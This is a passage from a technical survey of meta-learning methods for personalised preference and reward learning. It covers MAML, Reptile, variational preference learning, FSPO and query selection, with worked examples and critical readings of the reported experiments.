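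This can explain a null result on PRISM better than one on Community Alignment, whose replies were designed to differ. For Community Alignment, the frozen embedding is a more likely cause. The base reward model was trained on general preference data, which did little to reward keeping information about qualities that some people like and others dislike. RBD also applies the same weights to every prompt, so it would poorly fit someone who wants brief answers about cooking and long ones about health.

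People's choice of prompts may also reveal much of what is personal in their preferences. Kirk and colleagues note that a pooled model can learn different preferences for different prompts. If religious participants tend to ask about religion, the pooled model can learn to answer those questions as they would like, without any information about who is asking. Its accuracy then includes some adaptation to individuals, so adding personal weights can improve it less. Community Alignment's 2,582 shared prompts allow a cleaner test, because different people judged replies to the same message.

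Finally, people are inconsistent. Kirk and colleagues found that the chatbot a participant rated highest was also the one they ranked first in the same trial only 69% of the time. Asking the same people the same questions twice would show how much of the apparent disagreement between them is stable enough to learn. In some settings there may be a lot to learn. On *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), a test of reward models on user-specific preferences, the best general model scored below 76% in every domain, while an oracle was nearly perfect.

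## Meta-learning a starting point for new preferences

A reward model trained on only a few answers from a new person stays close to its starting weights. A company can use earlier customers' answers to choose starting weights from which a few answers are enough to fit the model to someone new. Most methods that do this build on model-agnostic meta-learning (MAML), which Finn, Abbeel and Levine (2017) introduced in *Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning for Fast Adaptation of Deep Networks*. "Model-agnostic" means that it works with any model that gradient descent can train.

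### One round of MAML

Each round of training imitates the arrival of a newcomer. The learner picks a past task i, makes a private copy of the starting point φ, and takes one or more gradient steps on a few of the task's examples. With a single step of size α, this inner update is

$$\theta_i' = \varphi - \alpha \nabla L_i(\varphi;\, D_i^{\text{few}}).$$

The learner then measures the loss of the adapted copy on other examples from the same task. The outer update changes the starting point to reduce that loss, summed over a batch of tasks:

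$$\varphi \leftarrow \varphi - \beta \nabla_\varphi \sum_i L_i(\theta_i';\, D_i^{\text{held}}).$$

After that it throws the copies away and keeps only φ. A real newcomer later gets the inner update alone.

Suppose a reward model has two weights, one for scenery and one for time saved, and both start at 0.5. A past commuter chose a road that scores 2 more on scenery and 1 less on time saved than the alternative. The chosen road leads by 2 × 0.5 − 1 × 0.5 = 0.5, so the model gave that choice a probability of 62%. Under the Bradley–Terry loss, a gradient step moves the weights along the difference in features, in proportion to the probability that the model gave to the other option. With α = 0.5,

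$$\theta' = (0.5,\ 0.5) + 0.5 \times 0.38 \times (2,\ -1) = (0.88,\ 0.31).$$

In a held-out answer, the same commuter chose a road that scores 1 higher on scenery and 2 lower on time saved than the other road. The starting weights give this choice a probability of 38% and the adapted weights give it 56%, so the loss falls from 0.97 to 0.57.

The outer update has to allow for the fact that moving the starting point also changes the inner step. By the chain rule, the gradient it needs is

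$$\nabla_\varphi L_i(\theta_i') = (I - \alpha H_i)\, g_i,$$

where g_i is the gradient of the held-out loss at the adapted weights and H_i is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss on the few examples. Here g is (−0.44, 0.87), and the full product is (−0.03, 0.67). With β = 0.1, the starting point moves from (0.5, 0.5) to about (0.50, 0.43). The scenery weight hardly changes because the inner step already raises it, and would raise it by less from a higher start. The weight on time saved falls because the inner step didn't lower it enough. One commuter can only pull the starting point towards their own tastes, so the learner averages over many.

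### Cheaper versions, and what the few steps amount to

First-order MAML leaves out H and uses g directly, which would have moved the starting point to (0.54, 0.41). This avoids differentiating through the inner step. Nichol, Achiam and Schulman (2018), in *On First-Order Meta-Learning Algorithms*, propose an even simpler method called Reptile. It takes several gradient steps on one task and then moves the starting point part of the way to where they ended:

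$$\varphi \leftarrow \varphi + \varepsilon(\theta_i' - \varphi).$$

With one gradient step per task, Reptile is the same as ordinary training on everyone's data. Nichol and colleagues show that with several steps, the average update includes an extra term that makes gradients from different batches of the same task more alike. A step on some of a person's answers then also improves predictions of that person's other answers. On a standard test of recognising images after five examples of each class, MAML scored 63.1%, first-order MAML 63.2% and Reptile 66.0%, so the shortcuts seem to lose little accuracy.

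Nichol and colleagues also describe a case where pooled training learns nothing useful. The tasks are sine waves with random phases, which average to zero everywhere, so a pooled model learns a flat line. MAML and Reptile also find a starting point that predicts roughly zero, but a few training steps on ten points are enough to fit the right wave. A population split evenly between people who love flattery and people who hate it would be similar. Nichol and colleagues still expect pooled training followed by fine-tuning to remain a strong competitor, and they had no success with Reptile in reinforcement learning for that reason.

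The inner step is closely related to shrinkage. If the loss is ½(θ − ȳ)², where ȳ is the average of a commuter's own readings, one step with α = 0.2 gives 0.8φ + 0.2ȳ. This is the same estimate as in the earlier example of a commuter with four noisy answers, with φ in place of the population mean. A second step would raise the weight on the commuter's own data to 0.36. Xu, Ratner and colleagues (2019) describe the general version in *Learning a Prior over Intent via Meta-Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. For a linear model with a quadratic loss, a few steps from φ give the most probable parameters under a Gaussian prior centred on φ. The step size, the number of steps and the curvature of the loss determine how tight the prior is. They call this a coarse approximation for neural networks, but it still suggests that MAML, like other forms of shrinkage, can serve people with very unusual tastes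 badly.

### Why the two updates use separate answers

If the outer update used the same answers as the inner one, it would favour starting points from which the model can quickly memorise what a person has said. In the example, the adapted model gives a probability of 81% to the answer it has just trained on and 56% to the held-out one, which is the kind the company wants to predict. *A Representation Learning Perspective on the Importance of Train-Validation Splitting in Meta-Learning* (2021) describes splitting each task's data into training and validation sets as the usual practice.

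Nichol and colleagues tested whether first-order MAML needs separate examples for its inner steps and outer update, using images of handwritten characters. Accuracy held up when the outer update used fresh examples, but fell when its examples overlapped heavily with those from the inner steps. Changing the step size didn't help. They suggest that after a few steps on an example, its gradient provides little new information. Reptile has no separate outer test, and its accuracy did not fall.

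Splitting each task's data between the two updates isn't always better. *How Important is the Train-Validation Split in Meta-Learning?* (2020) analyses a linear problem and shows that, in general, only the split version optimises for the best starting point for new tasks. But if the data really follow the assumed model, using all of each task's data for both updates gives a strictly lower error, even when both methods are tuned. The paper reports that this can happen on real tasks too. Splitting is a drawback in preference learning because someone who has answered six questions has few answers to spare. I still expect most designers to split, since they rarely know that their model is correct.

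### Twenty times fewer queries for a robot

*Few-Shot Preference Learning for Human-in-the-Loop RL* (Hejna and Sadigh, 2022) uses MAML to teach robots from comparisons. Each task is a goal, such as closing a window. While a simulated arm practises, a user compares pairs of short clips of its behaviour. The reward model scores each moment of a clip and applies the Bradley–Terry formula to the totals. A standard reinforcement learning algorithm then trains the arm on the learned reward.

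They compare their method with PEBBLE, which trains the arm in much the same way but learns each task's reward from scratch. Both used Meta-World, a set of simulated household and manipulation tasks. Hejna and Sadigh pre-trained their reward model on ten tasks and tested it on six others, with five random seeds. The simulator answered the queries from the true reward function, so the answers contained no mistakes. For each new task, they allowed one twentieth of PEBBLE's maximum number of queries:

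| New task | Queries allowed | PEBBLE's maximum |
|---|---|---|
| Close a window | 200 | 4,000 |
| Close a door | 200 | 4,000 |
| Unlock a door | 500 | 10,000 |
| Press a button | 500 | 10,000 |
| Open a drawer | 1,000 | 20,000 |
| Sweep an object into a hole | 2,500 | 50,000 |

(The last column is the allowance multiplied by 20. Elsewhere Hejna and Sadigh give PEBBLE's figure for opening a drawer as 25,000.)

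The arm reached a success rate near 100% on almost all tasks. On every task except pressing the button, it eventually did as well as an arm trained on the true reward. PEBBLE learned nothing useful from the smaller allowance, and with its full allowance it did about as well as the new method or slightly worse. Halving the allowance again made little difference on three of the six tasks.

This is strong evidence that data from earlier goals can replace queries about a new one. It is weaker evidence for MAML in particular, because PEBBLE used no earlier tasks and the comparison doesn't include a reward model pre-trained on the same ten tasks without MAML.

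### Resetting the reward model

Hejna and Sadigh collect answers in small sessions of 8 to 20 queries in these tests. After each session, they reset the reward model to its pre-trained weights and adapt it again on all the answers collected so far.

Restarting from the pre-trained weights lets the model train on all the answers together, which matters because the clips change as the arm improves. Early clips might show the arm waving near a window, and later ones might show two ways of pushing it shut. If the model continued from its latest weights, it would already have trained many times on the early answers before it received the later ones. MAML also optimized the pre-trained weights to be a good starting point for adaptation, and there is no reason to think that the weights left over from the last session share this property.

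A version that began from the pre-trained weights and kept training without resets generally did better than PEBBLE but worse than the full method. Hejna and Sadigh take this as evidence for re-adaptation, but this version also used a different optimiser from the start, so the reset may not explain the whole gap. In a further test on running at a target speed, the version without resets did nearly as well as the full method.

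Adaptation wasn't always brief either. Hejna and Sadigh allowed up to 40 MAML steps, and if the model still predicted fewer than 95% of the collected answers correctly, they trained it further with an ordinary optimiser.

### The earlier data that the factor of 20 leaves out

Hejna and Sadigh pre-trained on 25 variations of each of the ten earlier tasks, such as different positions for the same drawer. They used 6,000 labelled queries per variation, or 1.5 million in total.

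Across the six new tasks, the method used 4,900 queries, compared with a maximum of 98,000 for PEBBLE, a saving of about 15,500 per task. If each pre-training query counted the same as a new one, the savings would equal the number of pre-training queries after roughly 97 new tasks.

In the experiment, the simulator could compute the answers to the earlier queries because it already had a reward function for every task. A robotics company that has written reward functions for its first ten products could do the same. If a company's earlier tasks are individual users' preferences, people would have to answer the queries. At five seconds per comparison, 1.5 million comparisons would take about 2,100 hours. Fewer might be enough, but Hejna and Sadigh don't report how well the method works with much less pre-training data. The factor of 20 covers only the saving for the next user and leaves out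 the work of collecting the pre-training data.

### Human answers and a real arm

In Hejna and Sadigh's main experiment with human answers, one expert user trained two policies with each method on four tasks, answering between 36 and 100 queries per policy. On two simple tasks, moving a point or an arm to an unmarked goal, the pre-trained method got closer to the goal than PEBBLE. The pre-trained method also did better at closing a window, which PEBBLE never managed. Answering all the queries for a task took between 22 minutes and an hour, including the time the four policies spent training.

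To make its questions informative, the system selects pairs for which several copies of its reward model give conflicting predictions, but these pairs often looked identical to the user. Hejna and Sadigh let users skip such questions and added more randomly chosen ones. In the window and door tasks, pre-training made the questions easier because the arm soon began to touch things. For example, one late question under the new method had the user choose between a closed window and an open one, while PEBBLE's had the user choose between two similar arm positions.

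Four users then each trained one policy per method on the arm-reaching task, with 48 answers per policy. The pre-trained method beat PEBBLE for all four. Its results started to decline when fewer than about 75% of a user's answers agreed with the true reward. The sample was small, and all four users were familiar with robot learning. They also judged progress towards a goal set by the experimenters, so these results don't show how well the method would learn their personal preferences.

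Hejna and Sadigh again used simulated answers as preferences, trained the policies in simulation, and then transferred them to a real Franka Panda arm. With their method, the arm stopped an average of 5.6 to 6.1 cm from the goal when reaching, compared with 10.5 to 12.9 cm for PEBBLE. When pushing a block, it left the block an average of 5.6 cm from one goal and 18.8 cm from the other, compared with 17.3 and 28.0 cm for PEBBLE. These averages were all better than PEBBLE's, but none met Hejna and Sadigh's definition of success, which is within 2.5 cm for reaching and 5 cm for pushing.

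### When the new task is unlike the old ones

When a robot arm was trained to close a door using human answers, pre-training caused negative transfer. The simplest solution is to slam the arm into the door, and PEBBLE made some progress on this task. The pre-trained reward model instead encouraged the arm to grasp the handle first, as many of the earlier tasks would have required. Hejna and Sadigh think pre-training constrained the new reward too much.

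They also expect that training from scratch would beat adaptation if a new task were very different from the earlier ones, but they don't test this. Most of their tests favour transfer. In the running test, for example, they pre-trained on ten speeds from 0.25 to 2.75 metres per second and tested on 1.5, the middle of that range. Their method needed only about 100 queries, while PEBBLE did much worse even with 1,000. It would be interesting to see results for a speed well outside the range, such as 5 metres per second.

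Xu and colleagues use demonstrations to test a modest change in the tasks. Their method applies MAML to maximum entropy IRL. The inner update fits a neural network reward function to a few demonstrations, and the outer update changes the starting point so that the adapted reward function makes other demonstrations of the same task more probable.

In their first environment, an agent crosses a map to reach one object while avoiding two others, and prefers dirt to grass. The reward network takes only the image as input. It learns from demonstrations on one map and is then tested on a new map where the same objects have moved. This is a harder test than Gleave and Habryka's gridworld, where the lava never moved. With fewer than ten demonstrations, MAML clearly beat the alternatives, even with objects that had never appeared in training. Learning from scratch caught up at about 20 demonstrations.

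The second environment consists of simulated houses seen from the agent's viewpoint, with 1,004 training tasks. In each task, the agent either goes to a place or object, or carries an object somewhere else. The table gives success rates, averaged over three seeds, for new tasks with five demonstrations each.

| Reward network | Fetch, familiar houses | Navigate, familiar houses | Fetch, new houses | Navigate, new houses |
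|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAML start, before adaptation | 6.0% | 35.3% | 4.3% | 34.6% |
| MAML start, after adaptation | 52.3% | 90.7% | 56.3% | 91.0% |
| Random start | 42.4% | 87.9% | 48.1% | 89.9% |
| Ordinary pre-training, then adaptation | 37.3% | 83.7% | 38.3% | 89.7% |

MAML beats a random start by 8 to 10 percentage points on fetching and 1 to 3 on navigation. The MAML start is nearly useless for fetching until the network adapts, so its value lies in how well the network learns from the five demonstrations. Xu and colleagues also report an overall figure of 77.3% for MAML in familiar houses, which looks like a mistake because the mix of tasks implied by the other rows would give about 72%.

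Ordinary pre-training was worse than a random start in all four columns, a comparison that Hejna and Sadigh's experiment lacks. Pre-training probably did worse because these goals conflict. A cup may be the target of one task and irrelevant to the next, so the average reward for going near it is a poor guide to either task. Chatbot users agree with each other much more, which may be why pooling their answers helps so much.

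The method takes a lot of computation because the learner has to solve a planning problem for each inner and outer update, then differentiate through the inner update. It also needs a finite environment whose rules are given in advance.

### Why the adversarial version failed

Gleave and Habryka tried to remove these restrictions by combining Reptile with adversarial IRL, which learns from simulated runs and can handle continuous positions and speeds. They considered extending their penalty on differences between tasks to neural networks, but a network's parameters can vary widely in how much changing them affects its rewards. Reptile doesn't require specifying which parameter differences matter. Their method samples a task, runs several steps of adversarial IRL on its demonstrations, and moves the reward network's starting point towards the result.

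The test environment was a car in a valley between two hills, each with a flag at the top. Touching the correct flag earns 100 points, and touching the other loses 100. In the easy version, the correct flag is always on the same side for a given task. Adversarial IRL solved this version from a handful of demonstrations without using other tasks, so meta-learning had little to improve.

In the harder version, the correct flag has a fixed colour but changes sides at random between episodes, so an expert drives left in some episodes and right in others. Single-task adversarial IRL couldn't reliably find a good solution even with 100 demonstrations, and the meta-learning version failed too. Reptile moves the starting point towards wherever the inner learner ends up, which doesn't help if the inner learner makes no consistent progress.

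Gleave and Habryka think the underlying problem is that there are two distinct kinds of good behaviour. They compare it to mode collapse in generative adversarial networks, where the generator produces only one kind of output although the data contain several. This explanation is a conjecture, but the baseline's failure shows that the problem was already present without meta-learning. They also found that the learned reward was often overfitted to the policy trained alongside it, and that new policies trained on it usually failed. Glazer and colleagues later found the same failure when they learned from a single task.

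### Meta-learned weights for chatbot users

Cai and colleagues apply MAML to comparisons of text. Their method, Meta Reward Modeling, represents each user's reward as a weighted combination of two base reward functions, which take a frozen reward model's embeddings as input. The inner update is a single step that changes only the user's two weights. The outer update changes both the shared starting weights and the base functions. Training uses 10% of each user's data for the inner update, or ten answers from a Reddit annotator who gave 100, and the other 90% for the outer update.

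The method also gives extra weight to users whom the model still predicts badly after adaptation. If L_i is a user's loss in the outer update, the learner multiplies it by

$$\sigma\!\left(\frac{L_i - \tau}{\gamma}\right),$$

where τ is a threshold within the current batch of users and γ controls how sharply the weight changes. Cai and colleagues use γ = 0.5 and batches of two users. If the two losses are 0.9 and 0.5 and the threshold lies halfway between them, the multipliers are 0.60 and 0.40, so the harder user counts one and a half times as much. The emphasis is mild, and deliberately so: concentrating on only the hardest users made training unstable and didn't help those users. A high loss can also come from someone who answers inconsistently, and extra weight on that person's answers would mostly add noise.

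Half of the users in each dataset took part in training, and the other half were newcomers who supplied a few answers at the end. The table gives accuracy for both halves together, averaged over 20 random splits.

| Method | PRISM | Reddit, 100 answers per earlier user | Reddit, 150 answers per earlier user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older base reward model | 59.5% | 62.6% | 62.6% |
| Newer base reward model | 60.3% | 64.4% | 64.4% |
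| Pooled model | 64.4% | 67.8% | 68.1% |
| LoRe | 63.0% | 68.3% | 68.6% |
| Meta Reward Modeling, older embeddings | 64.9% | 68.8% | 69.3% |
| Meta Reward Modeling, newer embeddings | 65.3% | 69.6% | 69.7% |

Cai and colleagues' headline result on PRISM is 65.3%, compared with 64.4% for the pooled model. But they write that most competing methods use embeddings from a reward model that they cite as the older version. On the same embeddings, their method scores 64.9%, so the like-for-like gain is probably 0.5 points instead of 0.9. The gain on Reddit is 1.0 to 1.2 points, so the gains are small but fairly consistent. LoRe scores 63.0% on PRISM, which is below the pooled model and far below the 71% that its developers reported, adding to the doubts about the 71% figure.

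Cai and colleagues then removed parts of the method one at a time. The table gives the results for newcomers on PRISM. Judging by the first row, these runs used the older embeddings.

| Version | All newcomers | Worst-served 10% | Worst-served 20% | Worst-served 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 64.9% | 37.9% | 43.9% | 53.2% |
| Without meta-learning | 63.1% | 36.1% | 41.9% | 51.4% |
| Without emphasis on hard-to-learn users | 64.5% | 37.2% | 43.5% | 52.7% |
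| One network in place of the base rewards | 63.8% | 37.2% | 42.8% | 52.5% |

Meta-learning matters most. Without it, separately trained personal weights do worse than the pooled model, which scores 64.2% for new users. Emphasizing hard-to-learn users adds 0.4 points overall and 0.7 points for the worst-served tenth of users.

An accuracy of 38% is worse than guessing, and Cai and colleagues take such results as a sign that existing methods struggle with atypical preferences. Much of this could be chance. PRISM's median of 19 comparisons per person would leave about ten for testing. If the model had a 65% chance of predicting each answer for every user, the unluckiest tenth of users would still average about 37% on ten answers each. So we can't tell from these figures whether the model really predicts some people's preferences badly. Testing the same users again on new answers would help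 settle this.

It is also unclear how much of the overall gain comes from personalization. Accuracy for newcomers rose as they supplied more answers, which suggests that their own data helped. But adding a second base reward helped only slightly, and adding more had no noticeable effect. With one base reward, a positive weight only rescales the scores, so the model is almost a pooled model unless many users get negative weights. If it does nearly as well as the full method, most of the advantage over ordinary pooling may come from how Cai and colleagues train the shared part, which would fit the earlier finding that personal terms added nothing on Community Alignment. They could check this by giving each newcomer someone else's weights.

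## Meta-learning to infer preferences from context

MAML gives a reward model a good starting point, but the model still has to train on each new person's answers. Another kind of meta-learning adapts to a new person without changing the weights. For example, a company can use data from past customers to train one network that takes a few of a person's answers and some new options as input, and predicts which option that person prefers. When a new customer arrives, the company includes their answers in the input.

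### What replaces the gradient steps

The goal is the same as before: low loss on a task's held-out data, given a few of its examples. The difference is that an encoder, a part of the network, now turns the few examples into a summary z_i:

$$\min_{\varphi}\; \mathbb{E}_{i \sim p}\Big[ L_i\big(\varphi, z_i;\; D_i^{\text{held}}\big)\Big], \qquad z_i = \text{enc}_{\varphi}\big(D_i^{\text{few}}\big).$$

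In training, the company picks a past commuter, feeds five of that person's answers to the encoder, measures the loss on the person's remaining answers, and adjusts φ. *FSPO* (Singh, Hsu et al., 2025) calls this black-box meta-learning because general-purpose layers process the examples and no designer specifies how to adapt.

| | Adaptation by gradient steps | Inference from context |
|---|---|---|
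| Work for a newcomer | Some training | One pass through the network |
| Stored for each person | Adapted weights | The examples, or a short summary |
| Needed from past tasks | A good starting point | The whole rule for turning examples into predictions |
| Given many more examples | Further training can fit them | Gains depend on what the network learned to do with long inputs |
| Typical failure | Staying too close to a bad start, or memorising | Ignoring the examples |

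Inference from context usually needs more past tasks than gradient-based adaptation, because gradient descent makes some progress from almost any start, whereas an untrained encoder is useless. It also has no obvious fallback when its predictions are wrong, whereas Hejna and Sadigh could keep training their reward model when it still got a user's answers wrong after adaptation. But it is hard to say which approach predicts people better, because neither Singh and colleagues' main baselines nor those for variational preference learning, discussed below, include a gradient-based meta-learner.

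### Predicting unfamiliar agents

Rabinowitz, Perbet and colleagues (2018), in *Machine Theory of Mind*, trained a network to predict how software agents would act from a little of their past behaviour. Psychologists use "theory of mind" to mean the ability to represent what others want and believe. One part of the network turns each past episode into a list of numbers and adds the lists together. Another part summarises the current episode so far, and a third uses both summaries to predict the agent's next move and which object it will eventually take.

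In the simplest test, each agent chose among five moves at random, with its own fixed probabilities. Agents in one population nearly always repeated a favourite move, while those in another spread their moves more evenly. If a new agent moves left once, then by Bayes' rule the chance that its next move is also left rises from 20% to 96% in the first population, but only to 25% in the second. Networks trained on 1,000 agents from one population came close to the ideal predictions for that population. They had learned how much a single observation should change a prediction, which the weight w determines in the shrinkage formula.

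The agents in the next test had goals. Each walked around an 11 × 11 grid containing four objects, with its own reward for each object and a small penalty per step. Given one past episode, the network made predictions for a new map that broadly matched what the agent did. Rabinowitz and colleagues did not have the network output a reward function, but when they limited its summary of each agent to two numbers, agents with different favourite objects fell in different regions of that two-dimensional space.

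They then gave 20% of the agents a much higher penalty for moving, so an agent that took the nearest object might like it or might just be avoiding the penalty. If an agent had gone out of its way for a distant object, the network predicted that it would seek that object again from anywhere on a new map. If it had taken the nearest object, the network mostly predicted that it would take whatever was close. One episode was enough to make these predictions because the network had learned from other agents that both types existed.

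Rabinowitz and colleagues also trained their network on 120 agents that were themselves trained neural networks, and tested it on 120 new ones. Some agents were blind, some could see but had no memory, and some had both sight and memory. The network's summary of each agent used two numbers for the agent's type and two for its favourite object. For blind agents, the network left the favourite object at its default value, which makes sense because their behaviour reveals little about it. The network also learned that an agent can act on a false belief. This matters for inferring preferences, because an agent that heads for the place where its favourite object used to be may otherwise seem to want something else.

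These are good results for preference inference from very little data, but the test agents came from the same populations as the training agents. In the test with random moves, a network trained on one population made worse predictions about another. *A Review on Machine Theory of Mind* (2023) also lists the large amount of training data needed as a limitation. This matters for learning human preferences because recruiting people costs more than simulating agents. *ToMCAT* (2025) extends the design to teams, again using artificial agents.

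Predicting behaviour is also easier than learning a reward function. A network can correctly predict that a commuter will miss the turning for the coast road without representing that the commuter wanted to take it. To be helpful, an assistant needs to distinguish what people want from what they do.

### A user as a latent variable

Poddar, Wan and colleagues (2024), in *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning*, train an encoder on comparisons. From a user's labelled comparisons D_h, it produces a normal distribution q over a latent variable z, a list of numbers that stands for whatever is distinctive about the user. The reward model r(s, z) scores option s for a user with that z, and the Bradley–Terry formula turns scores into probabilities. Training maximises

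$$\mathbb{E}_{h}\Big[\,\mathbb{E}_{z \sim q(z \mid D_h)}\big[\log p(y \mid s_A, s_B, z)\big] \;-\; \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}\big(q(z \mid D_h)\,\|\,p(z)\big)\Big].$$

The first term rewards correct predictions of the user's answers y. The second, weighted by β, penalizes the distance between q and a standard normal prior p(z) that all users share. If z is one number and the encoder gives it a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.5, the distance is 0.82. If the encoder returns the prior for every user, the penalty is zero. The penalty is therefore another form of shrinkage, since z should depart from the default only as far as the user's answers justify.

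Because z is a distribution, it also represents how uncertain the model is about a user. But rewards learned for different values of z can have very different scales, which makes it hard to train one policy for all of them. Poddar and colleagues fix this by replacing each option's reward with the average probability, always between 0 and 1, that the user would prefer it to other options in the data.

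They first tested the method on simulated robots whose users had different goals, such as different destinations in a maze. A pooled reward model averaged two users' goals and led the robot to a place neither wanted. When z was inferred from a few comparisons, the robot usually reached the right goal, and in the maze it did about as well as a robot that was told the goal.

The main test on chatbot replies used two artificial users. One always preferred the more helpful reply and the other the more honest one, according to scores that a language model had assigned. Poddar and colleagues removed pairs on which the two users agreed, so a model that can't tell them apart should do about as well as chance. A reward model based on GPT-2 predicted 74.8% of choices with the latent variable and 49.8% without it. With four types of user, the figures were 61.5% and 53.5%.

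The task was easier than it may look because the encoder only had to tell two known types apart, and the users' example answers came from a fixed pool of 100 comparisons. The method tolerated some mistakes and still beat the pooled model when a quarter of those answers were flipped. With half flipped, the answers contained no information and the two models did equally well.

### When the encoder ignores the user

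A reward model can often make decent predictions from the prompt and reply alone. If it learns to do so before the encoder produces anything useful, using z does little to improve its predictions, and the penalty pushes z to its default value for everyone. The model then ignores differences between users, as a pooled model does. Kim and Kim (2026) report in *Swap-guided Preference Learning for Personalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that this happened when they retrained variational preference learning on larger base models.

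Kim and Kim test whether z changes when they reverse all of a user's answers, as if the user had the opposite preferences. In a toy dataset about pets, z barely changed with an 8-billion-parameter model but changed sign with a 3-billion-parameter one. Their own method adds a loss that encourages the mean of z to change sign when the answers are reversed. It also changes the encoder and reward model.

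| Reward model | Two types of user | Four types of user |
|---|---|---|
| Poddar and colleagues, pooled | 49.8% | 53.5% |
| Poddar and colleagues, latent variable | 74.8% | 61.5% |
| Kim and Kim, pooled | 62.6% | 57.4% |
| Kim and Kim, latent variable | 62.7% | 57.1% |
| Kim and Kim, swap-guided | 63.7% | 62.2% |

The top two rows use GPT-2 and the others use the 8-billion-parameter model. Kim and Kim's pooled model scored 62.6% on two types, which should be impossible on a balanced set of pairs where the types always disagree, so the two papers probably used different versions of the data. Kim and Kim's results show that the method can fail while its accuracy still looks like that of an ordinary reward model, though they don't show that the original 74.8% was wrong.

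Tuning the penalty doesn't reliably solve the problem. With four types of user, z collapsed at all three values of β Kim and Kim tried. With two types, it collapsed at the smallest value but not at one ten times as large, so an overly strong penalty can't fully explain the collapse. At that larger value, z varied across the data, but accuracy was no better than the pooled model's. Variation in z is not enough evidence of personalisation. Predicting each user's answers with another user's z would be a better test, as it was for shared bases.

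### Putting comparisons in the prompt

A language model can already process examples as text, so it doesn't need a separate encoder. Singh and colleagues put several of a user's past comparisons in the prompt and fine-tune the model to prefer the reply that the same user chose in a held-out comparison. Their method, few-shot preference optimisation (FSPO), repeats this across many users. For prompt x with chosen reply y_w and rejected reply y_l, the loss is

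$$\left(h - \frac{1}{2\beta}\right)^2, \qquad h = \log\frac{\pi(y_w \mid x, D^{\text{few}})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \log\frac{\pi(y_l \mid x, D^{\text{few}})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}.$$

Here π is the model being trained, π_ref is a fixed earlier version of it, and β again sets the strength of a constraint. Training raises the chosen reply's probability relative to the rejected one's, but only up to a fixed margin. The same model serves as the reward model and writes the replies.

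Singh and colleagues generated over a million comparisons with language models because real data on that scale would be expensive. The largest of their three test domains uses 1,500 invented people who ask general questions, though one sentence in the paper calls them real users. Sampling several replies from one model gave near-duplicates, with an average similarity of 0.94. To get more varied replies, the researchers asked for different viewpoints first and used several models, which lowered the average to 0.71.

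They also wanted each user's choices to be consistent. If a profile didn't mention food, the labelling model might choose a vegan recipe for that person in one comparison and a steakhouse in the next. So whenever a profile didn't settle a choice, they had a model pick an answer at random and add a matching detail to the profile. The uncertainty of the labels then fell from 0.64 to 0.13 nats (a coin flip has 0.69). They also regenerated data if users disagreed too much with one another. This makes the learning problem solvable, but it also means the designers decided how much structure the users would share.

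A language model acting as each invented person then compared replies with those of the original 3-billion-parameter model:

| Method | Win rate against the original model |
|---|---|
| Examples in the prompt, no further training | 63.2% |
| Variational preference learning | 67.3% |
| Pooled preference training | 72.4% |
| FSPO | 82.6% |
| FSPO, writing a user description first | 90.3% |
| Original model given the true profile | 90.9% |

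Pooled training achieved about two thirds of FSPO's gain over a 50% win rate. FSPO's extra ten points are still a large improvement, and having the model first write a description of the user worked nearly as well as giving it the true profile. How much training helps depends on the preference. In an easier test, where users differed only in education level, prompting without further training won 92.4% of comparisons, against 97.8% for FSPO.

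The test with real people had 50 participants and 11 questions. Each participant first answered some comparisons, which went into the prompt, and then chose between a personalised reply and a baseline reply without knowing which was which. Participants preferred FSPO's reply to the original model's 68.2% of the time, and to that of a model fine-tuned on varied replies 72.3% of the time. These results show that training on invented users can produce replies that real people like better.

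They are weaker evidence of personalisation, because neither baseline had been trained on pooled preferences, and a model with only that training beat the original model 72.4% of the time with the invented users. The experiment also didn't give participants replies based on someone else's comparisons. Singh and colleagues chose recommendation-style questions, such as those about travel, and left out questions about values, so the result may not extend to values.

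### Choosing what to ask

The learner can also choose its comparisons instead of taking whatever it is given. Poddar and colleagues select the questions whose answers should most reduce uncertainty about z, and in their simulated control tests this gave the same performance with half as many queries.

Ren, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Efficient Meta Reinforcement Learning for Preference-based Fast Adaptation*, treat the problem as a guessing game in which some answers may be wrong. Their method, ANOLE, starts with a pool of candidate values of z, each representing a possible goal. A predictor trained on earlier tasks predicts the answer each candidate implies for any pair of clips. If every answer were correct, the learner could halve the pool with each question, but with this strategy a single wrong answer would permanently eliminate the right candidate, as in Amin and colleagues' binary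 search.

ANOLE instead gives each candidate a weight. Suppose the learner will ask K questions in total, expects at most E wrong answers, and has asked k so far. If candidate z disagrees with m_z of the answers, its weight is

$$\text{vol}_z = \sum_{\ell=0}^{E-m_z} \binom{K-k}{\ell}.$$

This weight counts the ways the remaining answers could contain errors and still leave z possible. With K = 10 and E = 2, every candidate starts at 1 + 10 + 45 = 56. After one answer, candidates that agree with it have a weight of 46 and those that disagree have 10, so a mismatch lowers a candidate's weight without ruling it out. ANOLE picks the question that minimizes the larger of the two possible total weights. At the end, it chooses the candidate with the fewest mismatches.

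Tolerating errors reduces the number of candidates the learner can tell apart. Each answer can at best halve the total weight, so ten answers can reduce it by a factor of at most 1,024. Since each candidate starts with a weight of 56, the learner can be sure of finding the right one among at most 18 candidates, compared with 1,024 if all answers are correct.

Ren and colleagues tested ANOLE on six simulated movement tasks with ten queries each, flipping each answer with 20% probability. About a third of such runs would contain more than two errors, so the guarantee often doesn't apply. ANOLE did clearly better than greedy halving and random questions, though greedy halving did just as well when no answers were flipped. Random questions combined with ANOLE's candidate search beat a trained encoder that took the comparisons as input. This suggests that an explicit search can use yes-or-no answers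 better than an encoder can, at least when the set of possible goals is simple.

In a test on three of the tasks, a person answered the queries, again ten per run. The average error rate was 6.2%, and the learner performed better than with simulated errors. But the participant judged clips against an assigned direction of movement, so the test measured how accurately a person can apply a given goal. Two of the tasks only required the learner to distinguish forwards from backwards.

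Query selection saves data by getting more information from each answer, while learning across tasks reduces how much information the learner needs. Suppose there are 1,024 equally likely reward functions, so identifying the right one takes ten bits. If the answers to random questions are 90% predictable, each gives 0.47 bits, and the learner needs about 22 questions. If earlier tasks show that only 16 of the reward functions occur in practice, it needs only four bits, or about nine random questions. If all 1,024 remain possible but the learner always asks a question with an even chance of either answer, it needs ten questions. With both methods, it needs four questions.

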